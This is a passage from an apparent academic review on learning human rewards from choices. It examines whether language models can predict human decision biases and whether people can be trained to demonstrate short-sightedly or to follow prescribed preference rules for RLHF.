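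A learner that relied on such a model could go wrong when a person chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of θ. Suppose θ is either 4 or 8, and the person values an amount x at √x. She would decline the gamble at either value, so her refusal is no evidence about θ. But expected value theory predicts that she would gamble at 8, so the learner would take her refusal as strong evidence that θ is 4.

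Liu and colleagues also found that when the models used a person's decisions to infer what she wanted, their inferences correlated highly with those of human observers. People, too, tend to assume that others act rationally, so agreement with human judgement is a poor test of a bias model. Evans and colleagues judged their learner partly by whether people drew the same conclusions, and a language model could pass that test by making the same mistake as people.

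The models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024. Much of the later work measures how language models choose for themselves rather than how well they predict human choices, and a model could choose rationally and still predict human errors well. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that the models' choices are largely consistent with expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If such a model were used to simulate a person, it might reproduce her dislike of risk but miss her errors about probability.

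Studies that ask models to play human participants come closer to what a learner needs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated experiments from operations management in which people order stock or forecast demand. The models reproduced the direction of human biases, such as overreacting to recent changes when demand was stable, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's. A learner could use the models to guess the type of bias but would still have to measure its strength.

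Similar choices can also have different causes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examined tasks in which the chooser learns the odds from experience. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but the models' rates came from a strong tendency, absent in people, to follow the most recent outcomes. Matching overall rates isn't enough for a bias model, because it has to predict how choices change with the reward and the situation.

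Language models can also differ from people in how randomly they choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory to risky choices by people and language models, with separate rationality constants for gains and losses. Most models resembled people in their attitude to risk and their weighting of probabilities. But the human constant was 0.53 for gains and 0.022 for losses, which means people chose between losses almost at random. GPT-4.1's constant for losses was 39. A learner that used GPT-4.1's constant for people would treat a nearly random choice between two losses as almost conclusive evidence of what the person wanted.

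Language models could still be a source of bias models. They may help identify which biases to consider in a given task, and further training on human decisions could correct their tendency to overestimate human rationality. For now, a learner should check a language model's predictions against choices with known stakes before relying on them.

### Training people to demonstrate short-sightedly

Instead of discovering a person's bias, a designer could prescribe one by training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

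The designer would first have to choose a suitable bias. At the fork, the demonstrator's choice gives no information about θ if her discount is 0.8 but a good deal if it is 0.5, and this depends on which values of θ are plausible. The demonstrator would then have to apply the bias consistently to a reward that only she knows. Suppose a patient person is told to ignore anything more than three steps away, and to go to the far goal if the near one is worth nothing. If she always obeys, the learner's average log loss falls from 1.10 to 0.46. If she forgets one time in ten and heads for the far goal, a learner that uses the correct rate of forgetting reaches 0.64. A learner that assumes perfect obedience assigns zero probability to the true θ whenever she forgets and θ is 1 or 4.

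No published user study appears to have trained people to give short-sighted demonstrations. The nearest evidence is about comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose between short stretches of a driving game by a prescribed rule. Drivers lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. The rule was either partial return, which counts only the points collected during the stretch, or regret, which counts how much the driver lost by departing from the best possible play.

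Suppose one driver collects two coins while moving three squares away from the goal, and another moves three squares towards it and collects nothing. The first stretch scores −1 and the second −3, so the first is better by partial return. The second is better by regret, because the first driver now has to drive back three squares. Partial return is close to short-sighted judgement, since it ignores where a stretch leads.

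Ten people learned each rule, ten others learned neither, and everyone then judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's answers significantly closer to the intended rule. The rewards inferred after regret training produced near-optimal driving more often, but those inferred after partial return training did comparatively poorly. People can therefore follow a prescribed model more closely without the learner inferring a better reward. In a separate experiment, the screen showed each stretch's score under one of the rules, and both rules led to better rewards than the control.

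Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to a visually different game with different rewards. It did for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because learning regret, the harder rule, and then a new game tired people out. Partial return is the short-sighted rule, so the result is mildly encouraging for short-sighted demonstrations. But comparing two finished stretches of play is easier than acting out a short planning horizon at every step.

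A proper test would assign people known rewards and compare short-sighted demonstrations with ordinary ones. It should also include people who are asked only to show what they value, because Ho and colleagues found that deliberate teaching already makes a reward easier to infer. The participants would then move to a new task, and the learner would estimate their rewards without being told what they were. For a task such as driving, the test would have to take place in a simulator, because the short-sighted driver in Chan and colleagues' merging scenario revealed what she wanted by leaving the road.
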